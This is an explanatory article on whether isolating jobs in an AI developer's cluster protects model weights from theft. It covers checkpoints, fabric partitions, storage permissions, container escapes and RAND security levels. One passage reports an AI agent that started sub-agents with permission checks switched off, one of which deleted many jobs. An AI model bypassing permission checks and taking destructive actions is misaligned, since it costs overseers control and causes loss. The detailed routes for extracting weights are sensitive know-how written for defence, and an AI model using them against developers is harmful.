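# Does isolating jobs inside an AI developer's own cluster protect its model weights?

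## Model weights, shared clusters and the case for separating jobs

Job isolation is the set of controls that stop one job on a computing cluster from reaching the memory, storage, network traffic or credentials of another job in the same organization. A job is one unit of work, such as a training run or a test of a finished model. The cluster's software assigns each job to a group of machines, where it runs with its own code, identity and access to storage. The companies that build the most capable AI models run many jobs on shared hardware, and some of those jobs handle the weights of unreleased models. Separating the jobs can make the weights harder to steal, but how much harder depends on who the thief is and how they got in.

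### Weights and checkpoints

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They start with no useful content, and training adjusts them over weeks or months on thousands of accelerators (the specialized chips that do the arithmetic). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND that many later writers use as their standard, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the finished model, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

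The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. RAND considers this the smaller obstacle, because many more employees have to know the architecture and because an attacker might infer it from the weights. Once the thief has both, the developer cannot control the copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls such safeguards "effectively meaningless" once the weights are public, a judgment that also applies to stolen weights.

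A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training job saves at intervals so that the run can resume after a fault. It often includes the optimizer state, the running averages that the training procedure needs to resume. Hardware fails often in a run on thousands of accelerators, so developers cannot do without checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a checkpoint is therefore also a portable copy of the model, and finds that existing security standards do too little to protect it. Other copies of the weights exist wherever the developer runs or tests the model.

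At two bytes per parameter, each copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender, because a transfer that large out of a building is easier to notice than the theft of a password file. Inside the cluster, that advantage disappears because jobs move terabytes of data all day.

### How a cluster runs many jobs at once

On a typical day, a developer's cluster might run one very large training job, hundreds of small experiments, a service that lets staff use unreleased models, and a batch of safety evaluations. A researcher submits a job by specifying the program, the data it needs and the number of accelerators. The scheduler queues the job, finds free machines, starts the program on them and reclaims them when it finishes. Little data stays on the machines for long. They read code and datasets from shared storage and write checkpoints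 back to it, so a job can restart on different hardware.

The fabric is the high-speed network that joins accelerators across machines during training. The management plane consists of the systems that control the cluster: the scheduler, the orchestrator that starts and restarts packaged programs, the manager that configures the fabric, and the small controllers on each server's board that can reboot the server or replace its firmware. Anyone who administers the management plane can usually reach every job, however the jobs are separated from one another. FAI calls the management plane a multiplier of the "blast radius" because a compromise there can spread across the cluster.

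Network fabrics do little by themselves to separate jobs, because training requires fast communication between machines. A frontier model does not fit on one accelerator, so the job splits it across many, which must exchange partial results at every step before any can continue. One slow link delays the whole run, so engineers removed intermediate steps from transfers between machines' memory. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one machine reads or writes another's registered memory without involving the second machine's operating system in each transfer, so a firewall inside that operating system never handles the traffic. RDMA was adopted early by supercomputing centres, where a single operator ran every machine and put its defences at the outer edge.

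A network card in such a cluster commonly runs at 400 gigabits a second, fast enough to move two terabytes in forty seconds. According to FAI, most traffic now runs between machines inside the data center, so segmentation and inspection equipment at the perimeter is much less useful to defenders.

Cloud providers have long kept customers apart on shared machines, but an AI developer can't simply copy them, because the providers have an easier rule to enforce. Two customers have no reason to read each other's files, so a provider can deny all access between them and treat any exception as a fault. Inside one developer, people need that kind of access to do their work. An evaluation team needs last night's checkpoint, a researcher starts a new experiment from a colleague's model, and everyone uses the same datasets and libraries.

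Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, where anyone with access could see the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, Reuters story in The Indian Express). OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories under strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the weights. Job isolation inside a developer has to restrict this kind of sharing without stopping the research it supports.

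### Theft, sabotage and denial of service

An intruder who crosses from one job to another can steal a copy of the weights, stop the work through denial of service, or sabotage the model by changing the training data, code or weights so that it performs worse or has hidden behaviour. Developers tend to group these threats together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, defines its security goal as preventing "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models. RAND's security levels cover only theft.

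The distinction matters because a control can work well against one harm and do little against another. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's document, describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that it was trying to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Job isolation that let each job's identity delete only its own jobs would have limited the loss, but it would not have prevented theft of the weights. A developer can restart a deleted job and often retrain a spoiled model, but cannot recover a stolen copy from whoever took it.

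### Attackers and security levels

A claim that model weights are secure against theft means little unless it specifies the attacker. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack each should withstand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), reprints the full definitions of the classes.

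| Class | Size of one operation | Typical actors | Level that should withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual hackers, groups on low-priority work | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with few resources and significant access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
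| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access to the organization's systems, willingly or under pressure. RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates in the same class, OC3, because defending against each costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer can therefore be well defended against one and poorly defended against the other.

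RAND describes its higher security levels more cautiously. It says an SL3 system can "likely thwart" its attackers, but describes an SL5 system only as one for which somebody could plausibly claim this. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve, and it asked for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Its 32 interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

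The realistic opponent for job isolation is OC3, which includes both an outside group that has got code running somewhere in the cluster and an employee who can already submit jobs. OC4 operations are harder to stop, but isolation could serve as one of several layers of defense against them. No single control does much against OC5. Weaker attackers still matter because some of them can get code into a job without breaking into the company. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through open-source software as highly feasible for every class, including OC1.

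The classes also need some adjustment over time, because they are based on numbers of people and months, and AI tools change what a person can do in a month. The Indian Express story describes an operation that was small by headcount, in which three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security firm, used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository.

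### Where developers stand

The best recent estimate comes from *Closing the AI Security Gap* (Bearman, 2026), published on 21 May by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It rates the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. Theo Bearman reports no audit and relies mostly on one company's own account. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says the company allows only approved programs to run, a measure RAND places at SL4, and limits the bandwidth out of the systems that hold weights. RAND's SL4 calls for such limits in hardware, while Anthropic enforces them in the network. Bearman found less public detail about OpenAI.

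A year earlier, in the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on SL5, placed most leading developers lower. She thought they were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4 and some "at a much lower security point". She presented this as her own estimate and noted that no company states its level publicly. The two estimates are compatible with a year of steady work, but both are personal impressions rather than measurements.

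Anthropic's statements give a reason to read "SL3" cautiously. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its current protections, describing more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and covering every stage of an attack, from first entry through movement between systems to extraction. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten of the controls now in place, including network segmentation, but the published version withholds the caveats on six of them. It also says that the protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that have chains of unknown software flaws, and that, in Anthropic's view, no frontier developer has protections that would. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team. If Anthropic is right, SL3 as the industry applies it protects against criminal syndicates better than against employees, and a company's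 claim to meet it doesn't establish whether one researcher's jobs can reach another team's weights.

No one credible claims to have reached SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, which runs the task force, states in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice does not reach SL5. It expects that, on the present course, automated AI research will arrive before SL5 security does.

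### Two positions on job isolation

People who favour job isolation argue that research clusters run so much unexamined code that one job will eventually run something hostile. Experiments change daily and pull in outside packages, and AI agents now write and launch some of them. If every job can read the checkpoint store and address every machine on the fabric, any one compromised job could expose the weights. If jobs are separated, the intruder gets only one experiment's data and must break a second barrier to go further, which takes time and gives the security team a chance to detect the attack. RAND's advice for SL3 is similarly to assume that the attacker already has access nobody expected, and to reduce what can be reached from there.

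Sceptics reply that a determined attacker will not stay inside the job. The attacker will look for a cluster credential (any key, token or account that the cluster accepts), preferably one belonging to an administrator or someone whose work requires the weights. Isolation lets through anyone who holds such a credential, even if it is stolen, and an intruder who controls the management plane can rewrite the boundaries between jobs. RAND warns that investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and many of the 38 routes to the weights that it catalogues, including bribery and physical entry, need not pass through another job. Separation also slows researchers down every day. The sceptics would rather put the effort into cutting the number of people who can access the weights, requiring a second person's approval for access, hardening the management plane and capping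 how much data can leave.

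## Tracing the paths from a job to the weights

How much job isolation would help depends on the cluster. If any experiment can read the checkpoint store, separating jobs on the network leaves the easiest route to the weights open. If the developer has already locked down storage, the network may be the easiest route left. Before choosing an isolation technology, a developer should find out which case applies by listing every copy of the weights, every ordinary route from a job to each copy, and the control on each route.

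### Listing the copies

To build the inventory, the security team starts with one model and follows it from its first checkpoint to its retirement. RAND names five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs. For each setting, the team asks the engineers which programs load the weights, where those programs read the weights from and hold them while running, and what the programs leave behind.

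The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) helps check the answers. It puts every system with direct access to the weights in a weight enclave, a separate zone that runs only approved code. Four kinds of work qualify for the enclave: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). If the inventory includes any other kind of job with access to the weights, someone should have to justify that access.

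Checkpoints are the obvious path to trace first, since each is a complete, portable copy of the weights that stays in storage after the job ends. FAI recommends that operators treat checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

Backups copy the checkpoint store to another location, often with weaker protection. RAND cites Uber, which kept backups of user databases in a non-production environment that attackers exploited. In a separate list of AI security controls, RAND recommends regular backups of the weights, which is sensible, but each backup is another copy to protect. Local disk caches add more copies, because a machine that has fetched the weights may keep them so that a restarted program loads faster.

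Researchers' own copies are the hardest to list. RAND warns that a network may contain several untracked copies, for instance because a researcher moved the weights to a separate server to work on them. Its SL2 measures require the developer either to block unauthorized copies by technical means or to search for them regularly. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed locations, and each new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

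Running jobs create copies of the weights that don't appear in file listings. A program typically loads weights into host memory (the server's ordinary memory) and then onto the accelerators, each of which holds a part. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the results of its own attempts, creates more copies because inference machines often generate the attempts while other machines update the weights. Hao, Hegde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM* that the new weights must be sent to the inference machines periodically so that the attempts come from a recent version. LMSYS, which develops open-source software for running models, describes one design for this transfer in *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026). The design keeps an extra 32 GB of weights in host memory for each training process.

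Work on faster restarts has a similar effect. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes a background program that keeps the weights in memory so that an inference engine can reuse them when it restarts. This cut loading time for one very large model from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. Several engines on the same accelerator can share the copy. Anyone taking an inventory of the weights would miss this copy if they assumed that the weights leave memory when an engine stops.

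Inference copies of the weights also last longer than most other copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in accelerator memory, describes training clusters as usually uniform and tightly controlled, and inference as spread across varied, sometimes rented hardware, with the same weights used for millions of requests.

### Matching paths to controls

A job can reach these copies in five ordinary ways. It can send a request to the storage service, which checks whether the job's identity has permission to read the file. It can open a file on a shared file system, which appears as a folder on the job's machine. It can read another machine's registered memory over the fabric. It can use the scheduler's interface to start work under a more privileged identity. It can also change something that a job with access to the weights later uses from a shared service, such as a cache of software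 packages.

The table lists these paths for each copy of the weights, along with the control that governs them. A fabric partition is a group of endpoints that can communicate only with one another, and "closed" means that such a partition stops a job outside the group.

| Copy | Path from another job | Control that governs it | With fabric isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint store | Storage request with the job's identity | Read permissions of that identity | Open |
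| Checkpoint store | Shared file system | File permissions; choice of which jobs get the folder | Open |
| Backups | Restore request or direct read | Separate permissions and encryption keys | Open |
| Local disk cache | Leftover files on a reused machine | Wiping disks between jobs | Open |
| Host memory | Memory read over the fabric | Partition membership; memory access keys | Closed |
| Accelerator memory | Memory read over the fabric | Partition membership; memory access keys | Closed |
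| Accelerator memory | Another process on the same machine | Dedicated machines; clearing memory; access rules of any weight cache | Open |
| Data in transit | Receipt by an endpoint outside the transfer | Partition membership; encryption | Closed |
| Inference servers | Management interface | Authentication of each caller | Open |
| Researchers' own copies | Shared file system or storage request | Limits on copying; regular searches | Open |
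| Any copy | Scheduler's interface | Rules on who may run jobs under which identity | Open |
| Any copy | Shared service, such as a package cache | Write permissions; signed packages | Open |

Fabric isolation closes the three of the twelve paths that involve memory or traffic on the fabric. The other nine depend on permissions, on what remains on a machine between jobs, or on who is allowed to send commands to the scheduler.

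Jobs inside the partition can still use the three paths that are closed to jobs outside it. In reinforcement learning, the training and inference machines exchange weights, so they have to share a partition. In the LMSYS design, the inference servers register their weight memory and provide the details through a programming interface, which the training side calls before it sends an update. A developer that places an unrelated experiment in the same partition relies on that interface to reject unauthorized callers.

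Attackers have already used the scheduler path elsewhere. RAND reports that they exploited flaws in Ray, a framework that many AI companies use to distribute work across machines, to compromise models, reach sensitive data and steal computing time. It also reports that hundreds of organizations, including Tesla, left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, on the internet without a password. Securing these consoles takes a password and a private network, which a fabric partition doesn't provide. Some inventories may also need to list Ray a second time, because the system that Hao and colleagues describe moves weights over Ray's own transport.

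### Do storage permissions matter more than fabric rules?

The count of nine to three is weak evidence that they do, because one easy path can outweigh several hard ones. A better reason is that one successful read of the checkpoint store can provide the whole model in a format meant for loading elsewhere, while a memory read provides a fragment. In LMSYS's largest test, each running copy of a one-terabyte model was spread over 32 accelerators, so an intruder would have to collect and reassemble every fragment while the job was still running.

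Known breaches support the same conclusion. In 2023, Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and keys, because an access token for its cloud storage covered far more than intended. RAND also cites a database of more than 20,000 American data breaches, over 11 percent of which involved an organization disclosing information by mistake. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can compare the two kinds of control on actual cases. Breaches of ordinary company data are weak evidence about training fabrics, because most of the victims did not have one.

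Fabric attacks would also be harder to notice. A storage service can log each read with the identity that made it, but RDMA bypasses the remote machine's operating system, so software there has no natural point to record reads. FAI finds that accelerator fabrics lack the usual inspection and enforcement points. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that the path is safe.

On some clusters the two controls also overlap. Certain shared file systems rely on the client machine to identify the user requesting a file, so file permissions offer little protection against a job that controls its machine. The effective control is then whether the machine can reach the file server, which is determined by a fabric rule if the server is on the fabric.

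The claim still holds for most clusters as advice about what to do first. A developer whose experiments can read checkpoints should remove that access before spending months on partitions. The order changes if general experiments share a partition with machines that hold weights, or if the file servers trust their clients.

The order in which paths are closed matters because an intruder needs only one gap. RAND points out that a less secure extra copy allows theft even if everything else is well protected. Suppose, for illustration, that an intruder in one job has a 30 percent chance of reaching the weights through storage and an independent 5 percent chance through the fabric. The chance that at least one path works is 1 − (0.70 × 0.95), or 33.5 percent. Closing the fabric path lowers it only to 30 percent, while closing the storage path lowers it to 5 percent and leaves the fabric as the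 next path to close.

The same reasoning applies inside a single control. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, notes that even the most advanced trusted execution environments, which use hardware to protect data while a program works on it, rely on dozens of components. A compromise of any one of them can expose the weights. If a developer enters such a system in the table as one secure row, the table omits dozens of possible gaps.

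### How fast an internal copy can finish

A link running at 400 billion bits per second can transfer a trillion-parameter model's 2 TB of weights (16 trillion bits) in 40 seconds. Real transfers are often slower, but even at a tenth of that rate, this one would take less than seven minutes.

A thief may not need all 2 TB. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits per weight, which would reduce the copy to 500 GB and the transfer to ten seconds. Some models consist of many specialist sub-networks, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises defenders to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. For this model, that means 200 GB, or four seconds. A full checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, which stores two four-byte averages per parameter and can add 8 TB, but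 a thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need it.

Developers' transfers show that these speeds are realistic. LMSYS moved a one-terabyte version of Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, from training machines to inference machines in 7.2 seconds. The older method, in which a few machines broadcast everything, took 53 seconds, and a transfer through disk took several minutes. The new method is faster than the single-link calculation implies because many machines send their parts at the same time. *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool from Kimi K2's developer, Moonshot AI, updates the same model across thousands of accelerators in about 20 seconds.

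Both sets of figures come from the tools' developers and describe authorized transfers between prepared machines. LMSYS found that registering the memory could take tens of seconds, longer than the transfer, so its system registers it once in advance. An intruder without that preparation would be slower, and one who had to write the copy to disk might need several minutes.

Several minutes is still too short for a person to receive an alert, check whether the transfer is legitimate and stop it. Transfer size is also a poor warning sign, because a reinforcement learning run makes transfers of the same size every time it updates its inference machines. The controls in the table must therefore block unauthorized reads automatically. Staff have more time to act once the thief tries to move the copy out of the organization, over links that are slower and carry large transfers less often.

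### How an inventory goes wrong

Most mistakes come from relying on documents that describe the access people intended to give. Microsoft's token, for example, had broader permissions than its purpose required. To find such errors, the security team has to query the storage system for what each job identity can currently read and compare the results with the inventory. It should also search the access logs for successful reads that match no listed path.

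Even organizations with strict rules find unexpected connections this way. Many classified networks that should have no link to the internet run automated tests for one. An expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. That is one person's estimate about government systems, but a research cluster changes much faster and has far looser rules.

Other inventories miss copies because their scope is too narrow. RAND's list of controls calls for a central inventory of "production" models. A developer that followed this wording literally would leave out the checkpoints of a model still in training, and unreleased models may be the ones a thief wants most. A search of all storage will find many of the copies that the inventory missed. The size of the weights helps, because an unexplained 2 TB stands out in a report on who is using disk space. The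 search cannot rely on matching checksums, because a four-bit version, or one split into pieces, will not match the original.

Copies in memory need a different check. In January 2024, researchers disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one process read another's private data from accelerator memory on the same machine. RAND notes that this data might include weights. Any inventory that treated a shared accelerator's memory as private to one job was wrong on the affected hardware. A developer can test for this by having one job write a harmless, recognizable pattern to memory and checking whether another job can read it.

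An accurate inventory also goes out of date when engineers change how a job runs. LMSYS first kept its extra copy of the weights in accelerator memory, then moved it to host memory to avoid the delay of registering it repeatedly. The move put the copy in a different row of the table, with different processes on the machine able to reach it. A yearly review could miss a change like that for months. A developer can catch it sooner by requiring engineers to update the inventory whenever they change code that loads, moves or stores weights.

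## Choosing an isolation boundary and testing that it holds

Once the inventory shows which paths to the weights are open, the developer must choose a control for each. The developer can isolate jobs with a sandbox on the host, ordinary network rules, partitions in the fabric, a DPU (a network card with its own processor), controls in the storage service, or physically separate machines. These options differ most in whether they still work if an attacker controls the host's operating system. A program that escapes its sandbox can gain that control, and the attacker can then change any rule the operating system enforces.

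| Layer | What it checks | Where | Who sets the rule | If the attacker controls the host's operating system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox: container | Files, networks and kernel requests open to the job | Host's kernel | Platform team | Fails |
| Sandbox: virtual machine | Access to the host's memory and devices | Hypervisor on the host | Platform team | Fails, but holds if the attacker controls only the system inside the virtual machine |
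| Ordinary network rules | Source, destination and port of a connection | Host software, or a switch or firewall | Network or platform team | Rules on the host fail; rules in a switch or firewall hold |
| Fabric partition | Partition key in each packet | Receiving adapter, and the switch if configured | Fabric administrator | Holds if the host cannot reconfigure its adapter |
| DPU | Traffic that passes through the card | The card's own processor | Network team | Holds if the host cannot reprogram the card |
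| Per-job storage identity | Token sent with each request | Storage service | Owner of the data | Holds, but the attacker gets the token of every job on that host |
| Separate machines | Nothing, because no connection exists | Cabling | Data center team | Holds, except through services that both sides use |

### Sandboxes on the host

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and runs it directly on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that an operator can limit which folders a container can access, which networks it uses and which requests it makes to the kernel. The kernel enforces these limits, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can remove them. A virtual machine gives the job its own kernel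 and places a hypervisor between that kernel and the hardware. An attacker who becomes administrator inside the virtual machine still has to break the hypervisor to reach the host.

Containers on AI clusters have an additional weak point because the programs inside them need access to the accelerators. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit provides that access, and parts of it run with high privileges on the host. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit that could let an attacker run code with elevated permissions. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) described it as a container escape and a possible severe threat to managed AI cloud services. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, rates the flaw as critical, with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Version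 1.17.8 of the toolkit or version 25.3.1 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator fixes it, according to AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory*.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw the day after publication and listed no exploitation, according to the record at GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database. The flaw is therefore evidence that the boundary can break, but not that thieves have used it. RedGem's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) lists it alongside an earlier flaw of this kind in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132.

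A developer should not rely on a container alone to separate untrusted code from a job that holds weights on the same host. If each job has whole machines to itself, an escape gives the attacker less, because no other job runs on that host. How much further the attacker can go then depends on the network and the storage service.

### Rules on the ordinary network

Besides the fabric, each machine usually has an ordinary network connection for logging in, fetching packages and calling services. In a Kubernetes cluster, software on each host commonly enforces the rules for this network, and an attacker who controls the host can disable that software. A network switch or separate firewall keeps enforcing its rules even then. Neither approach helps if the job can reach the same target over the fabric, where RDMA traffic bypasses the host's firewall.

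Operators can also inspect the content of traffic, but this slows large transfers. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a NIST draft that adapts general security controls to supercomputers, suggests inspecting a copy of the traffic while the original continues unimpeded. This can detect a theft but cannot block it, and if a transfer inside the cluster takes 40 seconds, the alarm may come after it has finished.

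### The InfiniBand partition key

InfiniBand is a fabric standard widely used in supercomputers and AI data centers. Its partitions are a good example of a fabric check because the rule is short and the hardware enforces it. Ethernet, the other common choice, groups machines in a comparable way using VLANs.

A central program, the subnet manager, configures every adapter and switch on an InfiniBand network. The administrator decides which machines belong together, and the subnet manager writes a partition key into a table on each member's network port. NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment, describes the key's format in its security guidelines. Fifteen of the key's 16 bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values. The remaining bit is 1 for a full member and 0 for a limited member. Two ports can communicate only if their partition bits match and at least one of the ports is a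 full member.

Limited membership is useful for shared services. If a file server is a full member and the machines running experiments are limited members, each experiment can reach the server but not the other experiments. The machines in a training run have to exchange data with each other, so they all need full membership in the run's own partition.

When a program opens a connection, it selects a key by its position in the port's table and cannot supply a different one. The adapter puts that key in the header of each packet, and the receiving adapter discards the packet if the key matches nothing in its own table. *InfiniBand Partitioning*, a set of slides from the internet standards body IETF, describes this check as required in adapters but optional in switches and routers. Turning it on in the switches adds a second check at the port next to each host, which still works if someone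 has tampered with the host's adapter.

An InfiniBand partition key separates traffic but does not authenticate users. It identifies a group of ports, and any program that can use a port gets that port's memberships, no matter who started the program. All members of a partition share the same fifteen bits of the key. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens, and the partition key plays no part in encryption. If an intruder uses a researcher's stolen account to start a job on a member machine, the job's packets carry a valid key and the fabric delivers them.

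Default settings can also undermine isolation. According to NVIDIA's manual for its fabric management software, every host port joins a default partition with full membership unless the administrator changes this. A port can belong to several partitions at once, according to the textbook extract O'Reilly's *Partition Key (P_Key)*, so a developer could create a partition for a training run and still leave its machines reachable from the whole cluster through the default one. NVIDIA's guidelines illustrate a safer arrangement, in which the subnet manager is the only full member of the default partition and every host is a limited member.

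Whether partitions hold against an attacker who controls the host depends on further settings. The adapter keeps its partition table in hardware and accepts changes only with a management key, which the subnet manager holds. The partition check does not cover management packets, so NVIDIA offers a firmware feature that stops a host from sending them, and another that stops the host's administrator from turning that protection off. The subnet manager identifies each adapter by a number the adapter reports, and a compromised adapter could report a false one. To guard against this, the operator can give the subnet manager a file listing which device belongs at each switch port, and the subnet manager will then not configure unlisted devices.

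All this comes from the manufacturer, whose guidelines include no independent test results. Anyone judging a developer's claim can use the guidelines to ask specific questions, because "We use fabric partitions" could describe a cluster with all these protections or one where every host can still reach every other.

Inside a partition, InfiniBand also checks direct reads of memory. The two machines agree on a remote memory key when they set up access, and the target's adapter rejects requests without the right key for that connection. NVIDIA states that even an attacker with full control of the host cannot disable this check. However, the check protects the weights only if the software gives the key to the right callers, as with the interface in the LMSYS design.

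### DPUs, storage identities and separate machines

A DPU can apply network rules on its own processor, with its own software. An attacker who controls the host cannot change those rules unless the DPU also accepts commands from the host, so the operator has to disable those commands. A DPU can control only the traffic that passes through it. If a server's accelerators use separate fabric adapters, a DPU on the ordinary network cannot control reads between their memories. Before counting a DPU as a control on a path in the inventory, the security team should trace which network card carries the traffic.

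A storage service that checks each job's identity does so on its own machines, so an attacker who controls the job's host cannot tamper with the check. The attacker can still use the tokens of the jobs running on that host. To limit the loss, the developer can issue tokens that cover only the files a job needs and expire when the job ends.

Shared file systems that trust the client machine offer less protection, and Guo and colleagues report in NIST's 2024 guide that most file systems in high-performance computing work this way. They advise against mounting these file systems outside the file system's security boundary, because a rogue machine that mounts one controls all its data. An AI developer's machines for general experiments should therefore not mount the file system that holds checkpoints, however strict its file permissions look. Separate encryption keys for each user or group can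 isolate users from one another, which encrypting the whole file system does not do, and can also keep administrators out.

Many jobs don't need permission to read the weights. RAND points out that most uses do not require flexible access to the full weights, so a developer can provide an interface that resists copying. An evaluation job, for example, can send prompts to an inference server and receive only the answers. Interpretability research and fine-tuning usually need more access, so the developer must still let some jobs read the weights.

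Physical separation comes in degrees. Giving each job whole machines while it runs removes the shared kernel, but the job still uses the shared fabric and storage, and the next job runs on the same hardware. The 2024 guide recommends resetting accelerators, rebooting machines and checking firmware and critical files between jobs, while acknowledging that operators have to balance this cleaning against keeping expensive machines busy. Separate clusters also remove the shared fabric, but they may still share an identity service, a package cache or a management plane, and an attacker can cross between clusters through any of these.

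### NIST's zones and OpenAI's clusters

Two public documents describe how these layers fit together. NIST's 2024 guide divides a supercomputer into four zones. People log in through the access zone, programs run in the computing zone, files sit in the data storage zone, and the management zone contains the scheduler and configuration systems. The guide strongly recommends using several physical networks so that, for example, administrative traffic does not share a network with the high-speed traffic between jobs.

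The 2025 draft adds rules for who may enter each zone. Only administrators can log in to the management and storage zones, and they reach the management zone by a separate route from ordinary users. In the computing zone, users can reach only the machines the scheduler has assigned to them.

Most of these rules protect the management plane and the file servers. A training run that holds unreleased weights and an experiment full of untested packages would both belong in the computing zone, where only the scheduler's assignments separate them. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that encrypting traffic inside the system may not be practical yet, and that a system with several tenants may need its own set of controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May, with 60 adapted controls, as in the draft. A developer that follows NIST's zones has a sound base but still has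 to decide how to separate jobs within the computing zone. The control list in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* is even more general. It recommends segmenting networks to isolate sensitive infrastructure, which a developer could do with zones alone.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* describes the company's research clusters as of June 2024. They ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Kubernetes to assign work. Access rules limited what each job could do, and separate policies checked every job's privileges and network access before it started. Jobs could connect only to approved internet addresses. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, a container system that handles many of a program's requests itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel.

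The strictest controls covered storage. Access to storage that held weights required approval from several people and expired after a set time. An internal tool used GPT-4 to suggest narrower roles to employees who might otherwise have requested broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

OpenAI's emphasis on storage permissions and outbound traffic matches the order of work that the inventory suggests for most clusters. The document does not describe fabric partitions or how OpenAI stopped one research job from reaching another's memory. It allows exceptions to the rules where research needs them, with other controls to compensate. It shows what one leading developer chose to protect first in 2024, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's present clusters, where the company now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code, as SecurityWeek reported in 2026.

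### Choosing how finely to separate jobs

A developer can isolate each job, group jobs by project or sensitivity, or build separate clusters. Finer isolation leaves fewer jobs within an intruder's reach but requires more changes as jobs come and go.

Suppose a cluster runs 500 jobs and 20 of them hold weights. Each of those 20 could be reached from 499 other jobs, which gives 9,980 possible routes to a job that holds weights. Placing the 20 in their own tier closes the 9,600 routes that start outside it, or 96 percent of the total. Separating every job from the others also closes the remaining 380.

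If a small research model and the company's most capable model share a tier, anyone who compromises the small model's job can still use the remaining routes to try to reach the other model. The developer can split the tier by model when the difference in value is large enough. Removing 96 percent of the routes may not reduce risk by 96 percent, because some routes are much easier to use than others.

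Separating every job on the fabric would create a lot of configuration work. If a cluster starts 1,000 jobs a day, each on 16 machines with eight fabric ports, the subnet manager has to add 128,000 table entries a day and remove them when the jobs end. An error in adding an entry stops a job, so its owner complains, but an error in removing one leaves two jobs able to communicate, and neither owner is likely to notice. At an error rate of one in 100,000, that would happen once or twice a day. With tiers, the tables change only when a machine moves between tiers.

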